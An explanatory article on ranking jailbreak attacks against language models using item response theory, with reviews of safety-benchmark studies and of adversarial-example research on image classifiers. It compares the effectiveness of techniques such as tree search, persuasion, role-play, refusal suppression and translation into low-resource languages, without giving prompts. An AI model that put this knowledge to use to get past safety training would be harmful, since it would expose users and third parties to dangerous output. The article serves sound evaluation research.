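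The published numbers would not show this directly. If each laboratory sets the average of its own attacks to zero, the first reports 0.4 for P and −0.4 for Q, and the second reports 0.25 for Q and −0.25 for R. Q's two values differ by 0.65, which is the offset between the scales. Subtracting 0.65 from the second laboratory's numbers puts Q at −0.4, matching the first laboratory's value, and R at −0.9.

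A link through one attack is fragile because it depends on Q behaving the same way in both laboratories. Ten common attacks would give ten estimates of the shift, which should agree apart from chance. By Franco's figures, a laboratory that had tested only Opus 4.8 would put tree search 1.10 above persuasion, while one that had tested only Fable 5 would put it 2.52 above. No single shift reconciles these gaps, so the link would fail. Under the two-parameter model, the laboratories also have to match their units.

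### Choosing the next attack

Once attacks have known strengths, a tester can measure a new target with only a few of them. One proposal, from the Stanford University textbook, is to calibrate a bank of attacks on a fixed set of targets, called a reference panel. A computer would then pick each attack based on the results so far. After a moderate attack, for example, it would pick a stronger one if the target resisted and a weaker one if the attack succeeded.

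The usual rule is to pick the attack with the most Fisher information at the current estimate of θ. For the two-parameter model, this is:

I(θ) = a² · P · (1 − P)

Information is highest when θ = b, because the tester learns little from an attack whose result is nearly certain. Information also grows with the square of the discrimination. For a target with θ = 0, attack A above provides 1.00 unit of information and attack B only 0.06. At θ = 3, A almost never succeeds and provides only 0.01, while B provides 0.03. The standard error of θ is about one divided by the square root of the total information.

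According to the textbook, adaptive tests need about a third to a half as many items as fixed ones for the same precision, and 30 to 50 well-chosen attacks would be enough for a useful estimate. The saving is smaller at the start of a test, when the estimate of θ may be far off. Chang and Ying, in *A Global Information Approach to Computerized Adaptive Testing*, therefore recommend starting with items that are informative over a wide range of abilities.

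Adaptive testing selects from existing attacks of known strength, whereas an adaptive attacker writes new, uncalibrated prompts in response to the target. Adaptive testing measures the target's robustness and takes the attacks' strengths as given. To calibrate a new attack, a tester can reverse the procedure and try it on targets whose robustness is close to the attack's suspected strength.

### Separate terms for technique, request, attacker and judge

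The strength of a single attack mixes the effects of the technique, the request, the attacker model and the judge. Rasch extended the theory to frames of reference with three or more factors, since a relationship found with one factor held constant may change when that factor does. Psychologists call the result a many-facet model. For jailbreaks it could be:

log-odds(success) = technique + request + attacker + judge leniency − θ

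The technique term then measures the technique's strength after adjusting for the other factors, which makes it a much better basis for ranking techniques than a raw success rate. Explanatory models also predict b from features of the prompt, such as its language, its length or the number of turns in the conversation.

Such a model can separate the effects of two factors only if the study varied them independently. In Franco's study, the newer attacker model faced only Fable 5.1. Raising both the attacker term and Fable 5.1's θ by 1 would leave every prediction the same, so the data can't show how much of the result is due to each. A simple attacker term also wouldn't explain the narrow gap between tree search and persuasion on Fable 5.1, because it raises both equally. Explaining the gap would require an extra term for how well a particular attacker carries out a particular technique.

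Judges cause the same problem. The formula can accommodate a judge who is equally lenient about everything, but not one who mistakes rambling text for compliance, because that error favours gradient search over role-play. Psychologists call a related problem differential item functioning (DIF), in which an item is harder for one group of test takers than for another of equal overall ability. An attack would show DIF if it worked better on one developer's models than on equally robust models from another. Human labels are needed to determine whether such a difference comes from the targets or from a judge who misreads one developer's style of reply, because a fitted model can't separate the two.

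A technique also has many variants, which a hierarchical model can represent by treating the strengths of persuasive prompts, for example, as draws from a normal distribution with its own mean and spread. The mean is the strength of persuasion as a technique, and the estimate for a variant with few results moves towards it. The spread measures how much the variants differ, which a ranking of techniques leaves out. If two techniques have means of 0.5 and 0 and both have a standard deviation of 1, a random variant of the stronger technique beats a random variant of the weaker one only 64% of the time.

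A single θ may not cover every kind of resistance. The textbook's *Application* chapter describes item response models with two or more abilities per test taker, so a target could have separate robustness scores for disguised requests and for persuasion. The chapter also warns that a system will look robust if it refuses every sensitive question, including legitimate ones. Adding some harmless requests to the test would show whether a high θ partly reflects such indiscriminate refusal.

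Adding a term for every pair of technique and target would reproduce any grid exactly, but would say nothing about a new target. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, describe a more useful approach called generalizability theory, which estimates how much each source of variation contributes. For a ranking of techniques, the main quantities are the variance between techniques, V_T, and the variance of the technique-target interaction, V_I. If the study measures each cell precisely, the reliability of a ranking based on the average over k targets is:

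reliability = V_T / (V_T + V_I / k)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula written in terms of variances. If the interaction variance is twice the technique variance, the reliability is 0.33 with one target and 0.91 with 20. The first figure is close to the agreement between single targets in the grid by Xu and colleagues. The formula assumes that the k targets are a random sample of the population the ranking is meant for.

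## What item response models show when fitted to safety data

In 2026, several research groups fitted item response models to large tables of safety test results, almost always with individual harmful requests as the items. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted such a model to real data with jailbreak techniques as the items. Kang's simulation used types of cyberattack as items, but its parameters were invented.

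The fits still test the assumptions that a ranking of techniques would need, most importantly that one number can describe a target's robustness and that an item is equally hard for every developer's models.

### One score per model

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models on each. Ranking the models by estimated robustness gave almost the same order as ranking them by raw score, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 1.00. This agreement is a weak test of the estimates, because both orders come from the same responses. Under the Rasch model the two orders would match by definition, since a model's raw score determines its θ.

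The estimates also separate models whose scores are all close to perfect. On a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues, 67 of 77 models gave safe replies more than 95% of the time, but their θ values ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of that spread comes from the log-odds scale. Scores of 95.7% and 99.9% have log-odds of 3.1 and 6.9, so they are far apart even without an item response model. The first score means 43 unsafe replies and the second means one, so the positions of the safest models depend on a few replies.

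A harder test is to predict results left out of the fit. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) took the last message from each of 2,622 multi-turn attacks and sent it to 79 models as a single prompt. They fitted a Rasch model to the results from 50 of the models, tried a few prompts on each of the other 29, and predicted each one's success rate over the full set. With five prompts per model, the average error was 12.5 percentage points. It fell to 10.8 when they combined the Rasch prediction with the raw success rate and a measure of how closely each model's replies resembled those of other models.

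That improvement could occur even if a single θ were enough to describe a model's weaknesses, because five replies give a poor estimate of θ, and knowing that a new model behaves like some familiar ones would improve the estimate. With 50 prompts, adding similarity to the raw success rate reduced the error by only 0.3 points. Helm and colleagues were also predicting an average over all the prompts, which a single score can predict accurately even if it predicts poorly which prompts will succeed.

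Robustness seems to carry over between sets of jailbreak prompts. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) fitted an item response model with several abilities to results from 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks. Without labels for the benchmarks' purposes, the fit produced two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as safety and general reasoning. Ignoring the sign, three sets of jailbreak prompts correlated with the safety dimension at 0.88 to 0.91, and HarmBench, which in this suite consists mostly of undisguised requests, at 0.90.

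These correlations leave room for disagreement between the sets. If two scores each correlate at r₁ and r₂ with the same dimension, their correlation with each other can be as low as:

r_min = r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

With both at 0.90, the minimum is 0.62. The agreement is also about the order of the models, and the crossing curves showed that this doesn't determine the order of the attacks.

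One of the jailbreak sets, WildJailbreak, includes 250 harmless prompts among its 2,250 to catch models that refuse too much. Ai2 found that the harmful prompts tracked safety, while the harmless ones tracked general reasoning more closely. Testers who include harmless prompts in a jailbreak test should score them separately. Otherwise, a capable model may look more resistant to jailbreaks because it is better at recognising harmless requests.

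### How many kinds of robustness

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covered eight benchmarks, about 5,000 usable items and 192 models. They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark, then looked for common factors behind the eight robustness estimates, using the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They chose three factors, though they consider only the need for at least two to be firmly established.

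The 47% figure is less informative about jailbreaks than it seems, because the benchmarks also cover truthfulness and unnecessary refusals. The factor closest to jailbreak resistance is called refusal strictness. Two sets of harmful requests load on it together with a benchmark of robustness to changes in style, and changing a request's style is a jailbreak technique. Models that refuse plain harmful requests thus tend to refuse restyled ones too. A benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful loads in the opposite direction, so strict models also refuse more requests that they should answer.

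Another factor, called contextual harm, combines a set of plain harmful requests with a set of health questions. These are the only two of the eight benchmarks judged by string matching, so the factor may partly reflect string-matching errors rather than a separate kind of robustness.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined a single benchmark, HarmBench, using the results of 81 language models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. The 398 items are 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers fitted each item response model to 80% of the responses and used it to predict the rest.

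The predictions were scored by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the fitted model gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better. Predicting the overall pass rate of 67% every time would score about 0.63.

| Fitted model | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|
| One dimension, two-parameter | 0.470 |
| One dimension, Rasch | 0.330 |
| One dimension, three-parameter | 0.322 |
| Three named dimensions, Rasch | 0.263 |
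| Three named dimensions, two-parameter | 0.258 |
| Seven harm domains, two-parameter | 0.255 |

The three-parameter model adds a minimum chance of passing for each item. The three named dimensions are direct, contextual and copyright requests.

The two-parameter model's score of 0.470 probably reflects a failure of the fitting procedure. The model contains the Rasch model as a special case, so it should fit the training data at least as well. Stewart and colleagues report the AIC, a measure of misfit plus a penalty for each parameter. Subtracting the penalty leaves a misfit of about 24,100 for the two-parameter model and 16,200 for Rasch, so the procedure evidently missed much better parameter values. The fair comparison is between the best one-dimensional model, which scored 0.322, and the three-dimensional model, which scored 0.258. The first typically assigned the actual outcome a probability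 of 72%, and the second 77%.

Copyright items account for much of that difference. Whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends largely on whether it memorised the lyric in training, which has little to do with jailbreaks. When Stewart and colleagues removed these items, the one-dimensional model had a log-loss of 0.293 and the two-dimensional model 0.278. The two-dimensional model still predicted better in all five random splits, but its advantage was about a quarter of its former size.

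The remaining split, between direct and contextual requests, is relevant to techniques because many jailbreaks work by adding context. Robustness to the two kinds correlated at 0.785 in the three-dimensional fit, so a model's robustness to direct requests accounts for about 62% (0.785 squared) of the variation in its robustness to contextual ones. However, the contextual and direct requests in HarmBench are for different things, so the split could come from the subject matter as well as from the context.

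Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, concluded instead that a single scale was adequate. They tested 315 harmful requests in ten languages and found that the main factor accounted for 7.4 times as much variation as the next. On another dataset the ratio was 3.3, just above their threshold of 3 for using a single scale.

Part of the disagreement may come from how many replies each study collected per prompt. Zhang and colleagues simulated data with one true dimension. With one reply per prompt, the main component explained only 24% of the variance because of chance differences between replies. With ten, the number they used for the real data, it explained 73%. A low share of variance in single-reply data is therefore poor evidence of several dimensions. But chance can't explain why extra dimensions consistently improved predictions of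 unseen responses in Stewart's study. The content of the tests probably matters more. Zhang and colleagues used only harmful requests, whereas Fonseca Rivera's suite included harmless requests and factual questions, and HarmBench included copyright items.

### Requests that are harder for one developer's models

Stewart and colleagues also tested the HarmBench items for differential item functioning between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated robustness and compared the developers within each band. For each item, they combined the bands into one odds ratio:

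OR = Σ(A·D / N) / Σ(B·C / N)

In each band, A and B are the numbers of passes and failures among one developer's models, C and D are the same counts for the other developer, and N is the total. A ratio of 1 means that equally robust models from both developers do equally well on the item. To set a threshold for flagging items, the researchers simulated 5,000 datasets with no developer differences. They flagged an item only if its result was more extreme than the most extreme result in 95% of those datasets.

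The test flagged 13 of the 398 items when models were matched on a single overall score, but only one flag remained when they were matched on separate scores for direct, contextual and copyright requests.

Suppose developer A's models refuse 90% of copyright requests and 70% of other requests, while developer B's do the reverse. If the test has equal numbers of each type of request, both developers' models average 80%. Comparing models with the same overall score then makes every copyright item look unusually easy for A's models and every other item look unusually easy for B's. Comparing models with the same copyright score instead removes the difference on the copyright items.

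The developers in this example still differ, but now in their scores instead of in the items. Stewart and colleagues warn that a score based on copyright items also reflects anything particular to how a developer handles copyright. Likewise, if a tester gave every target separate scores for persuasion and encoding, one developer's weakness to persuasion would show up as a low persuasion score. The technique-target interaction would then seem to disappear, even though an attacker choosing between persuasion and encoding would still have to know the target.

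The strict threshold also hides smaller differences. A looser threshold should flag about 20 items, or 5%, by chance. It flagged 94 with the overall score and 50 with separate scores, which is still more than twice the expected number. Some of the excess may arise because models from one developer share training methods, so a single quirk can appear in many of them.

The same test compared closed models, which had an average pass rate of 78%, with open-weight models, which averaged 51%. It found no strictly flagged items, meaning that no request was detectably easier or harder for the open-weight models than their lower overall robustness would predict.

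### Fits that include a term for the technique

The study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to estimating a technique's strength with an item response model, with translation as the technique. They modelled the chance of a safe reply as:

P(safe) = σ( α[ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

Here α is the request's discrimination, θ is the target's robustness and β is the request's difficulty in English. The term γ is the extra difficulty that a language adds on average, which is the strength of translation into that language as a jailbreak technique. The term δ is the target's deviation from that average, which is the technique-target interaction. The term τ allows for requests that become unusually hard to resist in a particular language. All three language terms are zero in English.

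The interaction was large enough to reverse the effect of translation for some models. GPT models were often most vulnerable in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict, but 22 of the 61 model configurations complied most often in English, including all 16 configurations of Grok and all four of DeepSeek. On average, Grok's configurations complied with 22.0% of the English requests and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Misunderstanding explains little of this, since a check classed only 2.2% of Grok's replies as failures to understand the request. No single value of γ could therefore describe the effect of translation on both Grok and GPT.

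The 22 cases are not all independent, because the 61 configurations are 16 base models run with different sampling settings. But the pattern also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on a second dataset, with eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations than on the first.

Even so, most of the predictable variation came from the target's general robustness and the difficulty of the request. Given one safe and one unsafe reply, the full model rated the safe one as more likely to be safe 94% of the time. The figure was still 87.5% for a language left out of the fit, where the predictions had to come mainly from those two factors because the model had no data on that language.

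Other studies have fitted mixed-effects logistic regressions, close relatives of the Rasch model, which estimate effects for techniques and targets while letting each request have its own difficulty. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) found that role-play, instructions that suppress refusals and strategic framing were effective. But the model it describes has no interaction term between technique and target, so it assumes the technique view instead of testing it.

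*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) did include such a term for jailbreaks that use images. Changing the kind of image made a large difference to the log-odds of success on Gemma 3 4B and GLM-4.1V-Thinking, a small one on Qwen3-VL 8B, and almost none on GPT-4o. The study only tested variations of one kind of attack, so it doesn't show how large the differences would be for broader techniques.

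The choice of request can matter more than any of this. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the standard deviation between harmful requests was 2.73 in log-odds, and the request accounted for 69% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded. On the multimodal data, the standard deviation between prompts was 1.92, so the odds of success are almost seven times higher for a prompt that is one standard deviation easier. A technique tested on slightly easier requests could therefore score higher than a stronger one.

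### Estimates from small families of models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the Rasch model's assumption that all items discriminate equally and rejected it on all eight benchmarks. The estimated discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark. If attacks differ this much, their item response curves can cross. The Rasch model still had the better BIC on seven benchmarks, because BIC heavily penalizes hundreds of extra parameters when there are only about 170 models.

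Identifying the most discriminating items is much harder. The researchers split the models randomly into halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half and re-estimated their discrimination in the other. Without priors, the second estimate was only 28% of the first on one benchmark and 38% on HarmBench. With priors, it was 68% and 76%. Predicting where two attacks will swap places in the ranking requires these values, so predictions from a fit without priors would often be wrong.

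Difficulty estimates seem steadier. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), which studied ordinary capability tests, fitted a Rasch model to a random quarter of its language models and found that the order of the questions was almost unchanged, with rank correlations of at least 0.998. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports stable estimates from only 12 models, chosen to span a wide range of ability. But a random quarter of the models contains the same kinds of model as the full set, and neither result shows that the order would hold for models with a new kind of safety training.

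Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested four estimation methods under 18,000 simulated conditions. The methods that can handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. Safety data often have both problems, with few models and many scores close to perfect. Stewart and Zhang both used variational inference, one of the four methods, which is fast but approximate.

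The number of models also exaggerates the amount of evidence. HELM's list of 81 includes the same Claude models with and without extended reasoning, and the same IBM models with and without a separate guard model. Five developers supplied 100 of Fonseca Rivera's 192 models. Survey statisticians use a simple formula for the number of independent cases that a clustered sample is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

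Here n is the number of models, m is the number in each family, and r is the correlation between members of a family. Eighty models in eight families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, would provide about as much information as 15 independent models.

A single model may act as several different test takers, depending on its system prompt. Helm and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B 100 different system prompts, and the success rate of the same attacks ranged from 22% to 80%. According to *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, difficulty and discrimination depend on the population of models tested and are not intrinsic properties of the items. For jailbreaks, the definition of that population has to include the system prompts and filters as well as the models.

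## What adversarial robustness research says about attack strength

Ranking attacks on image classifiers is simpler than ranking jailbreaks. In 2013, researchers found that they could make a classifier mislabel a photo by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. They called the altered photo an adversarial example. The attack succeeds if the label is wrong, so nobody has to judge whether a reply is harmful. Researchers also soon agreed on how to limit the attacker.

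### A budget defined without any model

The limit is the perturbation budget, ε. A digital photo is a list of brightness values, three for each pixel, which researchers scale to run from 0 to 1. The most common rule caps the change to any single value:

max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here δᵢ is the change to the i-th value. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets ε at 8/255 for the small photos in the CIFAR-10 dataset, so each value can move by at most 8 of its 255 steps. It uses 4/255 for the larger photos in the ImageNet dataset. Researchers chose these thresholds so that the altered photo still shows the same thing.

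The limit on how much an attacker may change an image, ε, means the same thing for every target model, because checking whether an image is within the limit only requires comparing it with the original. In item response theory, by contrast, an item's difficulty depends on which models supplied the data. However, ε does not measure how well a particular attack works within the limit.

For the best possible attack, the two are connected. Let S*(ε) be the share of test images that a classifier gets wrong under at least one permitted change. Every change permitted at 4/255 is also permitted at 8/255, so an image that the attack can break with the smaller budget stays breakable with the larger one. On any classifier, therefore:

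if ε₁ ≤ ε₂, then S*(ε₁) ≤ S*(ε₂)

With no limit at all, S* reaches 100%, because the attacker can replace the cat with a dog.

Nobody can run this ideal attack on a large classifier. Computing S* exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Practical attacks search for a damaging change and sometimes miss one, so their success rates are only lower bounds on S*. A practical attack may do worse with a larger ε, for instance by taking bigger steps and overshooting. This is a failure of the search, since every change that worked with the smaller ε is still available.

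### The only order that holds for every target

The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks and doesn't need ε. For a given harmful goal, let O_A be the set of inputs that attack A can use and O_B the set that attack B can use. Suppose that O_A includes everything in O_B, and that A always finds a successful input in its set if there is one. If B succeeds with some input, A has that input too, so A also succeeds. This gives a rule for every target:

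if O_B ⊆ O_A, then ASR(A) ≥ ASR(B)

Language models can reply differently to the same prompt, so the comparison is between chances of success. The highest chance in the larger set can't be lower than the highest in the smaller one.

An attacker who tries ten prompts from a list does at least as well as one who stops after the first five. Similarly, an ensemble runs several attacks and succeeds if any of them succeeds, so it does at least as well as each attack alone. If one attack succeeds on 40% of goals and a second on 30%, the two together succeed on between 40% and 70%. These comparisons assume that the target stays the same between attempts. If a provider suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests, the ensemble still matches the attack it runs first, but it may do worse than one it would have run later.

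Two attacks can be ranked for every possible target only if one can produce every input the other can. Suppose instead that attacks A and B can each produce an input the other can't. Only A succeeds against a target that refuses everything except A's extra input, and the reverse holds for a target that accepts only B's. These targets are artificial, and A might still beat B on every product now in use, but a new filter could change that.

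Nesting therefore gives a partial order, which ranks some pairs of attacks and leaves the others unranked. Most pairs of jailbreak techniques are unranked because neither set of prompts includes the other, as with persuasive and encoded prompts. Role-play prompts don't include the plain request either, so they can do worse than it, as the popular fixed personas did on GPT-4o. Adding the plain request to the attack would rule this out.

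Sometimes one technique contains another in theory but not in practice. Tree search uses a language model that rewords requests freely, so it could write any persuasive prompt, but it tries only a few dozen rewordings. In Luo and Han's tests, persuasion easily beat it on Llama 3.1 8B. Even when one technique does contain another, that doesn't determine how much stronger it is. An ensemble may tie with its best member on one target and have twice that member's success rate on another, so ordering techniques by containment can't provide the constant gaps of a Rasch scale.

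### When the weaker attack wins

If one attack can do everything another can but succeeds less often, the test is faulty. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used this idea to show that some defences only appeared to work.

Most strong attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how to change each brightness value to increase the classifier's error fastest. Some defences make the gradient useless by converting the brightness values into coarse steps, adding randomness, or passing the image through so many calculations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows too large to use. Gradient attacks then fail, even though changes that would fool the classifier still exist. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found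 that seven relied on this effect. Their new attacks defeated six completely and the seventh partially.

One of the seven defences replaced each brightness value with a row of on-off signals. A gradient attack reduced its accuracy only to 80%, but images built using a different model reduced it to 67%. The second attack should have been weaker, because an attacker with full knowledge of a classifier can also try images built using another model. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the broken gradient with a usable approximation, accuracy fell to 30%. A model trained the same way but without the on-off signals was better protected.

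They list four other warning signs, which follow from the same logic:

- An attack that takes one step beats an attack that takes many.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger ε doesn't increase success.
- An unlimited ε doesn't lead to 100% success.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that the five signs, which other researchers had begun to treat as a complete test, don't cover every case of obfuscation. Although a violation of the nested order is strong evidence of a failed search, the absence of violations is weak evidence of a good one.

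Jailbreak researchers can run similar checks. If 20 prompts drawn from a list succeed on more goals than the full list of 100, the cause must be chance, the judge or a mistake in the procedure. But persuasion can beat encoding on one model and lose to it on another without any such error, because neither technique includes the other's prompts.

### A fixed ensemble as a common yardstick

Flawed evaluations like those described in *Obfuscated Gradients* were common. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), other researchers quickly showed that most proposed defences had been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely. Researchers typically chose and tuned the attacks used to test their own defences, so a high score could mean a robust classifier or a badly tuned attack.

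*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed a standard test called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two attacks follow the gradient, using different measures of the classifier's error. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. The procedure is the same for every target, but it computes new images for each one.

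Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It reduced accuracy below the level reported in the original paper for all but one of the 49 classifiers without random components. The gap was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. Accuracy was also lower than reported in all nine tests of randomised defences.

The results for the separate attacks test whether rankings depend on the target even when judges and vague goals play no part. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that four of the classifiers got wrong, with ε at about 8/255:

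| Attack | Defence 1 | Defence 2 | Defence 3 | Defence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 20.7% |
| Gradient, first error measure | 38.3% | 97.9% | 10.5% | 60.0% |
| Gradient, second error measure | 40.5% | 99.5% | 100% | 67.7% |
| Smallest change | 39.9% | 41.9% | 100% | 20.7% |
| Random search | 33.4% | 28.6% | 64.2% | 79.6% |
| All four (AutoAttack) | 40.5% | 99.7% | 100% | 81.5% |

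Random search is the weakest attack on the first two defences and the strongest on the fourth, where the attack that searches for the smallest change didn't succeed on any image. The relative strength of attacks therefore still depends on the target, even with an agreed ε and an unambiguous definition of success. Some of this dependence probably arises because the defences made gradients hard to use. The ensemble never does worse than its best member because it includes all of its members' attacks.

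The order is much steadier among similar targets. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers tested at 8/255, the four attacks rank in the same order every time, apart from one tie. The second gradient attack is strongest, followed by the search for the smallest change, the first gradient attack and random search. According to Croce and Hein, the most robust defences are variants of adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on adversarial examples. But on nine classifiers of handwritten digits, random search comes first or ties for first every time. As the population view predicts, the ranking is stable within one group of targets and different in another.

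#### Scoring attacks against the best known result

AutoAttack was designed to compare classifiers. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, turned the problem round and ranked the attacks. They ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on up to nine classifiers, with at most 2,000 calculations through the classifier per image. For every image they recorded the smallest successful change that each attack found, and the smallest that any attack found. An attack's score on one classifier amounts to:

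score = Σ max(0, ε₀ − d) / Σ max(0, ε₀ − d*)

Here d is the smallest change the attack finds for an image, d* is the smallest change any attack finds for that image, and ε₀ is the budget at which the combined attacks succeed on every image. The sums cover the images that the classifier labels correctly without an attack.

Suppose the combined attacks break two such images with changes of 2 and 8 brightness steps, so ε₀ is 8, and the attack under test needs 4 and 10. Its score is 4 / 6, or 67%. An attack that always matches the best known result scores 100%.

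The ranking averages each attack's scores over all the classifiers, so it depends on which classifiers were included. The best attacks scored close to 100%, but none reached it. Scores also depended heavily on the implementation. One attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original code and about 26% in a popular software library. The library restarted the search five times instead of once, which used up the allowance before the attack could try smaller changes. If a precisely specified algorithm can vary this much, a technique as loosely defined as persuasion has even more room to vary.

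A jailbreak study could simplify the score by dividing the number of goals a technique breaks on each target by the number that at least one tested technique breaks. If a technique breaks 3 of 100 goals on a robust target and all the techniques together break 4, it would score 75%, which shows its relative strength better than its 3% success rate. The score would still depend on which other techniques the study tested.

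### Attacks made for one defence

A fixed test covers only the weaknesses its designers anticipated. A researcher builds an adaptive attack after studying the particular defence. The share of defence papers that included adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested 13 defences from leading conferences and defeated them all, even though almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks.

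One defence made the classifier's output jump erratically after tiny changes to the image, so the gradient at any one point was a poor guide to nearby points. Its developers reported that their best version kept 50.0% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over thousands of random nearby images, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Another defence added noise to each image and rejected the image if the classifier's scores shifted too much. Tramèr's team searched for altered images whose scores resembled those of ordinary photos, and the defence detected none of them.

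The averaging trick alone would not have defeated the second defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences, and concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. They were judging the tools of 2020, but their reasoning still applies because each defence can fail in its own way.

Tramèr and colleagues also criticise tests that rely on transfer. The developers of the erratic classifier had tried images built on an independently trained copy and described this as the strongest attack available without access to the classifier's internals. But two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside if their training starts from different random values. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less. The strength of a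 transferred image also depends on its source as well as its target. Croce and colleagues found that adversarial examples built on ordinary classifiers transferred well to both ordinary and robust ones, while those built on robust classifiers transferred well only to other robust ones.

#### Comparable numbers or true worst cases

A fixed attack gives success rates that can be compared across targets, but it may miss a target's worst weakness. An adaptive attack comes closer to the worst case, but it is a different attack on every target. Switching from one type to the other can reverse which of two targets looks more robust. Suppose a fixed attack succeeds on 60% of images against classifier X and 65% against classifier Y, while attacks built for each classifier succeed on 90% and 70%. X looks more robust than Y under the fixed attack but less robust under the adaptive ones.

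Item response theory can rank attacks by strength only if researchers try the same attack, or at least the same procedure, on many targets. Attacks that an expert tailors to each system do not count as a single item, and their success rate partly measures the expert's skill.

RobustBench deals with the conflict by using both. It runs AutoAttack on every classifier on its leaderboard, and a separate column shows the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. The leaderboard excludes types of classifier on which standard attacks are unreliable, such as those with random components. AutoAttack also has a built-in nested-order check, which raises a warning if random search lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Defence 4 in the table triggered this warning. Its developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%.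 When Croce and colleagues ran the random search from 30 starting points instead of one, accuracy dropped to 7.4%.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticizes the agreed budget of 8/255. It found that simple detectors catch almost all images that AutoAttack produces at this budget, so the attacks would rarely succeed in practice. It also found that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution increases. Using the same scale for every target therefore does not guarantee that the scale measures something of practical interest.

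### Why text has no agreed ε

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that all of this is harder for language models. Their main point about budgets is that whether a language model has failed doesn't depend on how much the attacker changed the input. An image classifier's correct answer depends on the image, so replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack, and the field needed a limit on changes to rule it out. A language model should never give instructions for a weapon, whatever the prompt, so the attacker can change the entire input and there is no natural limit to set.

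Even if a study limited how much an attack could change a prompt, that limit would be hard to measure. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook defines a budget for language as a maximum distance between two texts with the same meaning. Counting changed words doesn't capture this distance, because adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while translation preserves it despite changing every word. The textbook also lists several kinds of change, including paraphrase, new formatting and gradual escalation over a conversation, and there is no common unit for comparing a paraphrase with an extra turn.

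One proposal keeps the most useful property of ε, its independence from the target. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) limits how unusual a prompt's wording may be, measured by how often its short word sequences occur in a large text corpus. The limit is the same for every model, and loosening it can only add to the attacker's options, so the best attack can't get weaker. But like a perplexity filter, the limit would constrain gradient search and hardly affect persuasion or role-play, so it can't put all techniques on one scale.

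Researchers could also study a narrow problem, such as jailbreaks that add at most 20 words before a fixed request. The attack budget could then be measured in words. Rando and colleagues favour such well-defined problems because they let researchers measure progress. They also present the opposing view that unrestricted attacks are the real security problem and that the old image budgets were always a simplification. Both views can be right, since a ranking under the 20-word rule would be precise but would leave out long role-plays and multi-turn conversations.

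A budget would not make the search easier. Small changes to brightness values usually shift a classifier's output smoothly, so the gradient points towards better attacks. Words have no in-between values, so the gradient is a much weaker guide to which word to try next. When Rando and colleagues wrote their paper, people still found stronger jailbreaks than automated methods did. A reported success rate may therefore be much further below the true worst case than it would be for an image classifier. Several language-model defences have also proved less robust to adaptive attacks than their original evaluations suggested, continuing the old pattern of overestimated defences.

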